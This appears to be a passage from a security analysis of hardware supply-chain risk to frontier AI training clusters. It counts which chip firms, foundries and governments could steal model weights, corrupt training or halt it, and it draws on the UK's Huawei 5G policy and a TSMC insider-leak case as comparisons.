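Corruption here means making the finished model noticeably worse without the operator finding out in time. The graph for this goal is a plain OR gate, because a firm doesn't need to get anything out of the building. Nvidia alone is enough. SK hynix and Samsung are each probably enough too, because their memory supplies data to at least a quarter of the GPUs. A quarter is four times the faulty share that spoiled some of Tyagi and colleagues' runs.

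Micron and Aspeed are less certain. Micron may supply almost none of the memory, and Aspeed's controllers could affect the results only indirectly, through firmware. Depending on whether these two count, there are three to five solo firms, or four to six with TSMC. The list would probably be shorter for a planted backdoor, but nobody knows what coverage a backdoor needs.

Suppose the goal is to stop more than half of the training for a month. Nvidia alone is again enough. SK hynix alone is also enough if its share of this cluster's memory is close to its estimated share of Nvidia's supply. So is Aspeed, because every compute tray depends on its controllers, although an operator might replace those faster than it could replace GPUs. Samsung and Micron would each be enough only if Nvidia mixes memory from different makers in one package, which could put each firm's stacks in more than half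 of the GPUs.

The table shows the results for the six named firms that design or fabricate chips for this cluster.

| Goal | Smallest set | Solo firms if the foundry needs the designer | Solo firms if the foundry can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal one complete copy of the weights | 1 | 1: Nvidia | 2: Nvidia, TSMC |
| Make the finished model noticeably worse | 1 | 3 to 5: Nvidia, SK hynix, Samsung; perhaps Micron and Aspeed | 4 to 6: the same firms and TSMC |
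| Stop more than half of training for a month | 1 | 3 to 5: Nvidia, SK hynix, Aspeed; perhaps Samsung and Micron | 4 to 6: the same firms and TSMC |

The smallest set is one firm for every goal under both assumptions, because Nvidia is enough by itself. The argument about the foundry changes only how many firms would be enough alone here. It matters far more for clusters with several accelerator designers, where a shared foundry could be the only firm that reaches all the chips.

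The easiest way to cause corruption or stoppage is to compromise the weakest firm on the list, unless compromising two firms outside it would be easier. No public source ranks these firms by how well they would resist an OC5 attacker, so the table has no column for difficulty. Very strong security at Nvidia would do little to prevent corruption or stoppage if one of the memory makers were much weaker. Theft depends on fewer firms, so improving security at Nvidia and TSMC would reduce that risk more directly.

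### Firms the table leaves out

Board, tray and rack assemblers handle complete machines, though they don't design or fabricate the chips. Two racks can be enough for theft, so Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta and the rack integrator could each handle enough of the cluster. If the analyst assumes that an assembler could misuse its access without being caught, the number of firms that could each carry out a theft alone rises from two to as many as six. An operator has a better chance of finding an unexpected component on a circuit board than a change inside a chip, so the analyst can reasonably report the assemblers separately and say which inspections justify leaving them out of the count. Packagers and test houses need the same treatment.

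The unnamed makers of power supplies, optical modules and drives are also missing. Each could be able to stop the cluster alone if it supplies most of the cluster, and so could a substrate maker if manufacturers can act without the designer. The makers of optical modules and drives could also matter for corruption.

Treating two unknown makers as the same firm is cautious when looking for the smallest set, because it can only make that set smaller. But it can undercount solo firms, because merging two names gives the attacker one fewer firm to choose from. When counting solo firms, the analyst should therefore list each unknown maker separately and give a range, as the table does for Micron and Aspeed.

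## Repeat the count for clusters with several vendors

If Nvidia alone could compromise a cluster, how much a second vendor helps depends on whether its parts go into the same cluster or a separate one, and on who fabricates them. To keep the results comparable, the counts for the four builds below use the same goals as the single-vendor count and assume that the networks inside each cluster are unencrypted.

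### Who makes the alternatives to Nvidia

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, an American firm that also sells network chips, and TSMC manufactures them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, designs Trainium. Amazon publishes little about who manufactures it, but press reports name TSMC, and applying the cautious rule for unknown makers leads to the same answer. AMD owns no chip factories and orders its accelerators from TSMC, which also packaged AMD's MI300, as Patel and colleagues described in 2024.

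The last column of this table covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Accelerator | Designer | Foundry | Developers that train on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Nvidia | TSMC | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Google TPU | Google with Broadcom | TSMC | Anthropic, Google |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon | TSMC (reported) | Anthropic |
| AMD GPU | AMD | TSMC | OpenAI has ordered it |

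Anthropic has the best-documented mixed fleet. It trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and says this lets it match each workload to the most suitable chip. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* describes the use of three platforms as a deliberate strategy. The split is uneven, since ITPro reported that Amazon was still Anthropic's primary training partner and that the two had worked together on Project Rainier, a cluster with a million chips.

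OpenAI has trained mainly on Nvidia GPUs. In October 2025 it announced a large order for AMD accelerators, with deliveries due to start in the second half of 2026. The same month it announced a chip of its own design that Broadcom would help develop. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and also buys Nvidia racks. Meta and Microsoft design their own accelerators but still depend heavily on Nvidia's.

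### What Samsung and Intel make

A second foundry would matter more to the count than a second chip designer, but TSMC appears to make all the accelerators that train frontier models. Across all kinds of chips, TSMC had 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 5.9% (조, 2026, *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다*).

Samsung does make one Nvidia AI chip in volume, the Groq 3, which runs finished models and doesn't train them. Nvidia's chief executive named Samsung as the manufacturer in March (Asia Business Daily, *Jensen Huang*, 2026), and full mass production had begun by the end of August (Shaik, *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*, 2026). Samsung had last made chips for Nvidia in 2020, and Nvidia had since relied on TSMC alone for its GPUs and other AI chips (SamMobile, 2026).

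A compromised Groq 3 could not corrupt or stop a training run, but it would handle model weights. SamMobile reports that each chip has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, so storing the 4-terabyte model from the earlier theft example entirely in that memory would take 8,000 chips. A developer that ran its best model on an installation of that size should add Samsung's foundry to its list for theft, but not to its lists for corruption and stoppage.

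Other Samsung projects are further from use. In April, Samsung was preparing to produce Tesla's AI5 chip, which Tesla intends for cars, robots and the servers of xAI, another Elon Musk company (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung could soon start mass production of Tesla's advanced chips*). 조 reported in October that nearly all the early capacity of Samsung's new Texas factory was reserved for chips including AI5 and Broadcom's next generation of communications chips. If Broadcom's order goes ahead, it could put Samsung-made network chips into training clusters, but the factory was due to begin only initial operation at the end of 2026.

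Wang (2026) reported in July that Meta and Anthropic were considering chip deals with Samsung, in *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals*. DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir* describes an Anthropic accelerator that Broadcom is helping to design and Samsung might make, with a first run of about 200,000 chips. Neither report confirms an order.

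Intel's position is even less certain. Its chief executive said in November 2026 that Intel had signed the first outside customer for its most advanced process, 18A, but did not name the customer. The customer will use a version called 18A-P, which in June entered risk production, the stage at which a chipmaker produces small batches to prove that a process works (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Trade reports claimed in 2025 that Intel would make Microsoft's Maia 2 accelerator, which Intel neither confirmed nor denied, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). Analysts at the bank KeyBanc claimed in October that Broadcom would have Intel make network switch chips. Centrum.cz's *KeyBanc* (2026) doubted this, noting that more than five years of rumoured Intel contracts had not led to a single product.

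Microsoft has confirmed one relationship, for packaging. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reported that Microsoft would use Intel's EMIB technology, which joins several pieces of silicon in one package, for a Microsoft chip that neither company has identified. If that chip turned out to be an accelerator containing TSMC silicon, Intel would gain access to it and TSMC would keep its access.

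Intel also makes its own Xeon server processors, so a cluster with Xeons as its main processors has one important part from outside TSMC. This doesn't protect the accelerators, and it gives an attacker one more firm to target, since checkpoints pass through the main processor.

### Nvidia accelerators with Broadcom switches

In the simplest mixed cluster, Nvidia designs everything inside the racks, including the NICs, and Broadcom designs the switch chips that connect the racks. TSMC makes the GPUs and CPUs, and under the cautious rule it counts as the maker of the network chips too. Chu and colleagues expected Meta to build its Vera Rubin networks this way. The combination is well established. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the first GB200 clusters to use either an Nvidia switch or Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, and wrote that Nvidia's switches cost much more. Operators therefore have a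 reason other than security to mix vendors.

Broadcom's switches can carry weights between racks, and in many clusters some of them also carry storage and outside traffic. Broadcom could then read a full copy of the weights and send it out, so it could steal them alone. Nvidia could still do so, and so could TSMC if it can act without the designer. Adding Broadcom raises the number of designers and foundries that could each steal the weights from two to three. If the operator used Broadcom's switches only on an isolated network between GPUs, Broadcom would need a partner that could send the weights out, such as Aspeed.

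Broadcom could also stop the run, since the racks can't train together without the network, and it could probably corrupt the run by altering gradients in transit. It therefore joins the solo list for every goal. The smallest set still contains only one vendor, because Nvidia still reaches every GPU.

Encryption removes most of this extra exposure. With IPsec between the NICs, Broadcom could neither read the weights nor alter them unnoticed, and would remain on the list only for stoppage. Encryption protects less against the switch maker in the all-Nvidia design, because Nvidia both makes the switches and holds the keys.

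A cluster that looks all-Nvidia may already contain Broadcom chips. An optical module has its own signal processor, which cleans up data before sending it through the fibre. Patel and colleagues report that Marvell supplied all of these processors for Nvidia's H100 generation, but they expected Broadcom to take a substantial share in the next one. An operator that counts Broadcom only when it buys Broadcom switches could miss these chips.

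### Another designer's accelerators

Suppose the cluster has AMD GPUs and Broadcom supplies both the NICs and the switch chips. TSMC makes the GPUs and counts as the maker of the network chips. AMD or Broadcom alone is enough for theft, and so is TSMC on the cautious assumption. That makes three firms, one more than in a cluster designed entirely by Nvidia. Each of the three could also corrupt or stop the run.

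The memory makers need separate treatment because the published estimates of HBM shares concern Nvidia, and AMD may divide its orders differently. If the possible suppliers are again SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, at least one must supply a third or more of the memory, which is probably enough to corrupt a run. Whether one of them could stop more than half of the cluster depends on their shares and on whether AMD combines memory from different makers in one package.

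The solo list for theft in a TPU cluster is Google, Broadcom and TSMC. Switches with Broadcom chips would add no firm to it, because Broadcom already helps design the accelerators. When Google trains its own models, only Broadcom and TSMC are outsiders, since Google has to guard against its own insiders whatever hardware it buys.

A similar point applies to developers that rent computing power. Anthropic has to trust Amazon's staff and systems to some degree whenever it trains in Amazon's data centers. If it uses Nvidia GPUs there, it also has to trust Nvidia. If it uses Trainium, Amazon both designs the chips and operates the data center, so the number of firms that could steal the weights may fall by one. But Amazon is then responsible for more of the system, and Anthropic has fewer independent ways to detect problems in it.

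Trainium clusters can also contain other firms' chips on the data path. Patel and colleagues noted that Trainium 2 systems used many retimers from Astera Labs. A retimer receives a weakening signal, rebuilds it and passes it on, so it handles the data even though it does no training arithmetic. The GB200 reference design didn't need retimers between the GPU and the CPU, so an inventory copied from an Nvidia cluster would lack a row for them.

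### A fleet of three clusters

Suppose a developer has three equal clusters, one with Nvidia's chips and networks, one with TPUs and one with Trainium, and keeps a copy of its best model in each. Anthropic's fleet uses the same chip designers, though not in equal proportions.

Any one of Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, Amazon and TSMC could be enough to enable theft from the fleet. That makes five firms, compared with two for the all-Nvidia cluster.

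Stopping all three clusters for a month requires something from each. The top of the fault graph is an AND gate with three inputs, one per cluster:

- Nvidia or TSMC
- Google, Broadcom or TSMC
- Amazon or TSMC

If TSMC could not act alone, the attacker would need Nvidia, Amazon and either Google or Broadcom. But all three inputs depend on TSMC, so the smallest set is TSMC by itself. Buying from three designers has made the attack much harder for any one designer but no harder for TSMC.

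Corruption follows the same graph if each cluster trains a separate model from start to finish, but many developers would not work that way. If the developer pre-trains a model on the Trainium cluster and then refines it on the Nvidia one, either cluster could corrupt the final model. For that model the fleet is an any-one system, and a single designer is enough to corrupt it. The count for corruption therefore depends on which clusters each model passes through.

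Broadcom could also reduce the number of designers needed to stop the fleet. It helps design the TPUs, and its chips might be in the Trainium cluster's switches and the Nvidia cluster's optical modules. If it supplied essential parts for most of each cluster, it could stop the fleet alone, even though the developer had chosen three accelerator designers. The developer can check its purchasing records for Broadcom parts more easily than it can learn about the foundry.

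### One cluster from a second foundry

To isolate the foundry's effect, we can keep the same three designers and suppose that Amazon moved all the chips in the Trainium cluster to a second foundry. No developer has such a fleet. TSMC could still stop the Nvidia and TPU clusters, but it would need Amazon or the second foundry to stop the Trainium cluster. The smallest set of companies that could stop all three clusters would grow from one to two.

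The table covers accelerator designers, network-chip designers and foundries, and assumes that a foundry can act alone. A cluster counts as stopped if it loses more than half its training for a month. The corruption and stoppage columns give the fewest designers that could cause each outcome without a foundry, and the fewest foundries that could cause it without a designer. The corruption column assumes that each cluster trains its own model.

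| Build | Steal one copy of the weights | Damage the models in every cluster | Stop every cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, Nvidia throughout | 1 firm; 2 are each enough | 1 designer or 1 foundry | 1 designer or 1 foundry |
| One cluster, Nvidia GPUs and Broadcom switches | 1 firm; 3 are each enough | 1 designer or 1 foundry | 1 designer or 1 foundry |
| One cluster, AMD GPUs and Broadcom network chips | 1 firm; 3 are each enough | 1 designer or 1 foundry | 1 designer or 1 foundry |
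| Nvidia, TPU and Trainium clusters, all from TSMC | 1 firm; 5 are each enough | 3 designers or 1 foundry | 3 designers or 1 foundry |
| The same fleet, with Trainium from a second foundry | 1 firm; 6 are each enough | 3 designers or 2 foundries | 3 designers or 2 foundries |

The table leaves out the memory makers, which could make its last row wrong. SK hynix alone might be able to corrupt every model if it supplied a large share of the HBM in every cluster, and it might be able to stop every cluster if its stacks were in most of the accelerators. Moving Trainium to another foundry would not change that. The same holds for Aspeed if its management controllers are in all three clusters. The count rises to two only if the developer also finds a memory maker, a controller and network chips for the third cluster that the other two don't depend on.

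The choice of second foundry matters for the same reason. Samsung is the most likely candidate, but it also makes HBM for Nvidia. If Samsung made the Trainium cluster's chips and supplied a quarter or more of the memory in the other two, it could probably corrupt the models in all three clusters on its own. Intel makes no HBM, so in theory it would be the more independent choice, but it has not yet made an accelerator in volume for an outside customer.

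A cluster with Samsung-made accelerators would still depend on TSMC if it used SK hynix's HBM4, because TSMC makes the base dies for that memory. Nvidia's next custom memory may extend that dependence to every supplier. The News International's *Samsung to use TSMC's 3nm process for Nvidia's next-gen AI memory chips* reports that Nvidia asked SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to use TSMC for the base dies, and that Samsung accepted while keeping its own factories for standard memory. The accelerator that DonanımHaber describes for Anthropic would probably avoid this dependence, since Samsung might package it and its memory would be HBM3E, an older type whose makers generally produced their own base dies.

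A second foundry might also be added in a way that helps much less. *Samsung может получить контракты на производство 2-нанометровых процессоров Amazon Graviton 6* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google are considering Samsung as an additional maker of their next server processors. TSMC would make the first batches, and Samsung's full orders would probably begin in 2028. If the same racks held both foundries' versions of one processor, an attacker could target either foundry. To gain protection against stoppage, the developer would have to put each foundry's chips in a separate cluster.

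These plans are a response to a shortage. According to the same report, demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers might exceed supply by about 600,000 in 2026, and Nvidia might take 55 to 60 percent of the output. Cloud companies looking for capacity have no reason to put the second foundry's chips in a separate cluster unless someone asks them to.

### How much the pattern is worth

A rough calculation shows the trade-off better than the counts do. It gives each designer and foundry in the table an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, assumes that a corrupt firm always succeeds, and ignores memory. For the all-Nvidia cluster, theft and stoppage each have a probability of about 10%, because either Nvidia or TSMC alone could cause them. In the three-cluster fleet, the probability of theft rises to about 23%, while the probability of stopping the whole fleet falls to about 5%, nearly all of it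 from TSMC. Adding the second foundry raises the probability of theft to about 26% and lowers the probability of stopping the whole fleet to about 0.5%.

The three designers halve the risk of a complete stoppage, and the second foundry cuts the remaining risk by a factor of nine, but both make theft more likely. A 5% chance of corrupting each vendor is far too optimistic against an OC5 attacker. At 50%, the chance of stopping everything is 75% for the all-Nvidia cluster, 59% for the fleet and 52% for the fleet with a second foundry, while theft is close to certain in both fleets. Extra vendors help much more when each one is hard to corrupt.

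### Should a developer stay with one vendor?

One argument for a single vendor is that it is easier to vet. An all-Nvidia developer has one chip designer to investigate, while the three-cluster fleet has four, and a security team that can study one firm closely may learn very little about four. But outside vetting can't reliably detect an intruder whom the firm itself has missed, and Nvidia itself has hundreds of suppliers. The argument is therefore strongest for theft, because each added designer is another possible source of a leak. It is weaker for stoppage, because an attacker who corrupts the only designer, however well vetted, could stop every cluster.

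Integration is a better argument for a single vendor. When one firm designs the GPU, CPU and NIC, it can make them encrypt data for each other and prove to one another that they are running approved code. Combining parts from different vendors leaves more connections where data might be unencrypted or where each vendor assumes the other is doing the checking. Standard protocols such as IPsec solve this for the network between racks, but the links inside a rack are mostly proprietary (NVLink for Nvidia, ICI for Google's TPUs and NeuronLink for Trainium). Integration is a reason not to mix vendors inside a rack, but a weak reason not to use different vendors for separate clusters, since each cluster can be one designer's complete system. It also doesn't protect against the designer, who wrote the code and holds the signing keys.

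The third advantage is a single channel for updates. One team can follow one set of security notices and repair the whole fleet quickly, whereas a mixed fleet needs specialists in several kinds of firmware, and some clusters will probably stay unpatched for longer. The risk is that an attacker who controlled that channel could send altered firmware to every accelerator at once. Fast updates are the better defence against attackers with modest resources, who usually exploit published flaws that the victim has not yet repaired. A state that has penetrated the vendor may not need an unpatched flaw, so fast updates may offer less protection against it.

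The main argument for using several vendors is that no single chip designer could stop or corrupt the whole fleet. The shared foundry weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because a designer can probably alter a chip's design or firmware with much less effort than a foundry can. In the three-cluster fleet, Nvidia can no longer stop everything by itself, which is a real gain even though TSMC still can. Opponents can reply that using several vendors raises the risk of theft. Keeping the best weights in one cluster avoids most of that added risk, but then the developer can't run its best model on whichever chips suit the work. Anthropic gives that flexibility as its reason for having three platforms.

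Supporters also point to continuity of supply. A developer with software that runs on three kinds of accelerator can move work if one designer delays a product, raises prices or loses an export licence. This doesn't help if TSMC is the bottleneck, since all three designers depend on its manufacturing capacity.

On this evidence, a developer that mainly fears theft has little security reason to add accelerator vendors. A developer that mainly fears a long stoppage does have a reason, provided it puts each vendor's accelerators in separate clusters and checks the network chips, memory and controllers that the clusters share. Most developers fear both, so the most defensible arrangement is probably a mixed fleet in which only one cluster ever holds the complete weights of the most valuable model.

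### What the UK decided about 5G

The UK faced a similar choice in 2020. Its mobile operators were building 5G networks, and Huawei, a Chinese company, already supplied much of their equipment. Security officials considered Huawei a risk, but excluding it would leave the operators with fewer suppliers. According to the UK government's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*, the government's review of the telecoms supply chain had listed national dependence on any one vendor, especially a high-risk one, among its key risks.

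On 28 January 2020 the UK government announced a compromise, summarised in its *Factsheet 5 policy context and background*. High-risk vendors could not supply security-critical functions or sensitive locations, and could supply no more than 35% of the rest. The detailed advice came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, which described the cap as a balance between the danger from a high-risk vendor and the need for a diverse supply (NCSC, 2020). For 5G, the cap applied to both the number of base stations and the share of traffic they carried. Without the limit on traffic, a vendor with a third of the sites could have carried most of it.

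NCSC also said that, in older 4G networks, operators should always have two vendors for the equipment that connects customers, each supplying roughly half. No network should have two high-risk vendors, because NCSC did not believe anyone could manage the combined risk. High-risk equipment, whatever its share, was to stay out of the core, which authenticates users and controls the rest of the network. In the terms of a cluster count, the cap limits a vendor's coverage to prevent a stoppage, and the exclusion from the core protects functions where even a small share is too much.

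The compromise lasted less than six months. On 15 May 2020 the US government tightened its sanctions, and Huawei could probably no longer use American technology to design and make its chips. NCSC had judged the effects of earlier sanctions manageable, but it now expected Huawei to redesign its products with unfamiliar tools and components, which the British centre that examined Huawei's equipment might be unable to assess. On 14 July NCSC advised operators not to buy the affected 5G equipment. The British government went further the same day, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and requiring operators to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

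The government abandoned the cap before operators had finished reducing Huawei's share, so nobody knows whether a 35% share would have been safe. The ban left Ericsson and Nokia supplying most of the UK's 5G radio equipment, and later that year the government published a strategy for attracting more suppliers. It had chosen less diversity in order to remove a vendor it distrusted. The compromise ended because of a change further up the supply chain, in the tools and factories behind Huawei's chips, which a cap on equipment vendors did not cover.

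A developer could apply a similar cap across its fleet. Three equal clusters with accelerators from different designers would keep each designer at about 33%, just under the British limit of 35%, but the fleet would fail a cap on foundries because TSMC's share would be 100%. Within a cluster, a 35% cap offers little protection, because compromising far fewer than 35% of the accelerators can be enough for theft or corruption.

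Telecoms networks also fail differently from clusters. If a third of a country's base stations go down, many phones can still connect through the others, whereas losing a random third of a cluster's GPUs would disrupt nearly every rack. A phone network also doesn't need to decrypt the data it carries. NCSC noted that government networks could still run over public ones containing high-risk equipment, because they had their own security and did not rely on the public network to provide it. The same reasoning applies reasonably well to Broadcom's switches when the cluster's network traffic is encrypted, but an accelerator has to work on unencrypted weights.

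Vetting also differed. The UK had a centre for examining Huawei's products, and NCSC still described the company's engineering quality as low and its processes as opaque. The centre's oversight board had raised serious concerns in 2018 and found no material progress a year later. No developer is known to have a comparable centre for Nvidia, let alone for four chip designers.

The largest difference is that the British rules began with a judgement about which vendor to distrust. NCSC considered a firm's past behaviour, the quality of its engineering, who owned it, where it operated, and whether its home state could order it to act against the UK.

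## Check whether one firm or one government is one actor

NCSC's question about whether Huawei's home state could give it orders also applies to chip suppliers. Counting by firm assumes that each firm decides for itself. If one government can direct several firms, they may amount to one actor, and the count is too high. The count can also be too low if nobody inside a firm can alter its products alone, because an attacker then has to corrupt several people there. The analyst should therefore repeat the count by person and by site, and then by government.

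### How many people would have to cooperate

The same fault graph also works for counting people inside one firm. For firmware, one engineer writes a change, another reviews it, and someone else releases it with the firm's signing key. An attacker needs all three people if the firm really keeps those jobs separate, but only one if a single administrator controls the whole release system.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft has two controls of this kind: dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a critical operation, and two-person integrity, which bars anyone from working alone in the most sensitive areas. To see how much dual authorization can help, suppose that 200 engineers can each release firmware, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of working for the attacker. The chance that at least one does is 18%. If every release needs two of the 200, the chance that the attacker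 has enough people falls to 1.7%. If 100 of them can only write changes and the other 100 can only approve them, it falls to 0.9%.

The independence assumption is the weak part, because people who work for the same attacker often know one another. Two approvals also protect a firm only if they come from two people. If one employee can use another's login, the same person may have given both of the approvals on record.

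Sites need to be counted separately from firms. Suppose one firm's three factories each make a third of a cluster's accelerators, and staff at each factory could alter its chips without help from head office. Staff at any one factory could alter far more chips than theft requires, and staff at two could together stop more than half of the cluster. A count by firm would show one actor in both cases, because head office could order the change at every factory. Dividing the work by shift limits each group's access much less than dividing it by factory, because a leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in production and every shift works on it.

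The split in knowledge between designer and foundry also affects how many people an attack would take. A group inside the foundry would probably need someone with design knowledge, or stolen design documents, to make a specific, useful change, but not to shorten the chips' lives. Stealing weights is therefore likely to take more people than stopping the cluster, though nobody outside these firms can reliably estimate either number.

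Public evidence about internal controls is thin. In a 2026 ruling on a different case, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) recorded TSMC's statement that it strictly controls remote connections and the office environment and has staff sign confidentiality contracts. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a legal analysis, summarises press reports that TSMC gives access to key technology only to staff who need it, records who opened what, when, and from which device, and uses automated monitoring to flag unusual patterns for the security team. These controls limit who can read secrets, but they don't show how many people must agree before TSMC changes a manufacturing step, which is the number needed to count points of trust against altered hardware.

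The draft SL5 standard is more detailed, but it is meant for AI laboratories. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and vetting ranges from basic checks to interviews with the employee and their references. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances, but they list its sufficiency against a state as an open question. No chip designer or foundry has published a comparable scheme for the people who could alter its products.

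### What insiders took from TSMC

The best-documented recent case of insiders at a chip supplier involves an engineer who left TSMC's Fab 12 for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local subsidiary of a Japanese firm that sells TSMC manufacturing equipment. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that he asked former colleagues for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. He wanted data on the etching equipment used in TSMC's 2-nanometre process so his new employer could improve its machines and win more orders.

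According to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*, one serving engineer opened a file on his work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and let the visitor photograph it. Another did much the same at home. A third, who had no right to use the database himself, used an unsuspecting colleague's password. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) dates his activity to between May 2024 and June 2025. The material he took included some on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nanometres.

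TSMC has not explained exactly how it found the leak. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that internal monitoring detected "abnormal access" to confidential files and that TSMC filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. That was almost two years after the first photographs. Prosecutors indicted three people in August, but not the engineer who had borrowed a password. His part emerged later, after investigators found TSMC files in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage and the former engineer named him.

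On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced the former engineer to 10 years in prison and the three serving engineers to six, three and two years. It also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for failing to supervise the former engineer, and suspended the fine on condition that the firm paid the same amount to TSMC and the treasury. The firm was the first company convicted under the amended National Security Act. One of its executives received a suspended sentence for destroying evidence. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that on 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the two engineers with the longest sentences. 章 mentions one more serving employee, whom prosecutors did not charge because they found no intent to use the secrets abroad and TSMC did not file a complaint against him.

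One outsider obtained secrets from at least three TSMC insiders, whom he reached through old friendships. This is direct evidence against treating each employee's loyalty as independent. But each insider handed over files without needing the others, so leaking a given file took only one person inside TSMC. Need-to-know rules limited what each could give away, which may be why the outsider had to keep asking.

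Counting by firm also works poorly for Tokyo Electron. AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the former employee's motive was mainly to improve his own performance at work. Tokyo Electron stressed that the court had found no organisational involvement, so a count of dishonest firms would leave it out. Yet TSMC's secrets were in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage, and a spy who broke into it could have read them without breaking into TSMC's own systems.

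Seniority can weaken internal barriers further. TSMC has accused a retired senior vice-president, who joined Intel in October 2025, of possibly passing on its secrets, and Taiwanese prosecutors opened an investigation. Intel said at the time that it saw no merit in the allegations. 章 relays TSMC's account that the executive had moved to an advisory post with no authority over the research department but still asked its staff to hold meetings and supply information. 章 thinks the staff would have found it hard to refuse, and that firms find secrecy rules hardest to enforce on their most senior people. Two-person controls have the same weakness if one person can give the other orders.

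### Stealing secrets is easier than altering chips

The TSMC case is evidence that insiders can leak a foundry's secrets for a long time, but not that they could alter its chips unnoticed. Stealing secrets is much easier because the thief only needs to read a file, can stop after one success, and leaves the product unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about AI research methods, some of which they think could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

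An attacker who wants to alter chips has to change something that other engineers also work on. The change has to pass inspection and testing, do something useful for the attacker, and appear in enough chips to matter. It also stays in the product, where someone may find it years later. The TSMC case is far from proof that one insider could compromise every accelerator.

Still, stolen secrets can make the harder attack easier. The main reason to think a foundry needs the designer's help is that it lacks the designer's knowledge. An attacker who got that knowledge from one talkative engineer would remove part of the barrier. The cautious count for a state adversary therefore keeps TSMC as a solo firm.

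States recruit insiders. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that Taiwan indicted a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. Prosecutors say the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military. The charges were still allegations, but they illustrate how a government with no legal authority over TSMC might gain inside access to it.

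### Three kinds of government reach

A government can also influence a firm through legal compulsion, ownership or physical control, without secretly recruiting anyone. It may have one of these powers without the others.

Legal compulsion means that a government can order a firm to do something, or to stop, and punish it for refusing. China has the broadest published duty of the four main countries here. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty applies to Chinese firms' operations abroad.

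American law is clearer about the government's power to block shipments than about its power to make companies alter their products. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government a firm basis for blocking chip exports. In 2016 the FBI used the All Writs Act of 1789 to get a court order telling Apple to write software that would weaken an iPhone's protections. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. It is therefore unsettled whether a US court could make Nvidia sign altered firmware, and an analyst counting for an OC5 adversary should assume that it might.

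The best-known chip laws in Taiwan and South Korea mainly restrict people from passing technology to foreign parties. Article 3 of Taiwan's National Security Act prohibits taking the trade secrets of "national core key technologies" for foreign states, China, Hong Kong, Macau or bodies they control, and Article 8 sets the penalties. These technologies include chip processes below 14 nanometres. South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act requires firms to get approval for exports of designated core technologies, including advanced memory, or at least to report them. These laws probably make insiders harder to recruit. They don't oblige TSMC or SK hynix to help an intelligence service, although a government can put heavy pressure on its largest exporter without a specific law.

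Ownership gives a government votes and sometimes a seat on the board. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC, South Korea's National Pension Service holds several percent of both Samsung and SK hynix, and the US government owns about 10 percent of Intel. 章 suggests that if Intel received TSMC's secrets, the US stake might bring Intel within Article 3 as a body controlled by a foreign state, but that seems a stretch for a 10 percent holding. A minority shareholder can influence investment plans and appointments much more easily than it can have an engineer change a chip, so ownership alone is a weak reason to count two firms as one actor.

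A government has physical control over the factories on its territory, whoever owns them. It can inspect them, close them or send people in, and so could an invading army. Bruyas writes that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A blockade of the island would cut off new accelerators and spares. An occupying power could instead keep the factories open and control what they made.

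### The count by government

The table below repeats the earlier counts with governments as the unit. It places each firm under its home government and assumes that a foundry can act alone. It also makes the deliberately severe assumption that a government can use every firm it has reach over. For the fleets, it leaves out memory makers, as the earlier table did.

| Build and goal | By firm | By government |
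|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cluster: steal the weights | 2 firms are each enough | US or Taiwan |
| Nvidia cluster: make the model noticeably worse | 4 to 6 are each enough | US, South Korea or Taiwan |
| Nvidia cluster: stop more than half of training for a month | 4 to 6 are each enough | US, South Korea or Taiwan |
| Nvidia, TPU and Trainium fleet: steal the weights | 5 are each enough | US or Taiwan |
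| The same fleet: stop every cluster | 3 designers or 1 foundry | US or Taiwan |
| The same fleet, with Trainium made by Samsung: stop every cluster | 3 designers or 2 foundries | US alone, or Taiwan and South Korea together |

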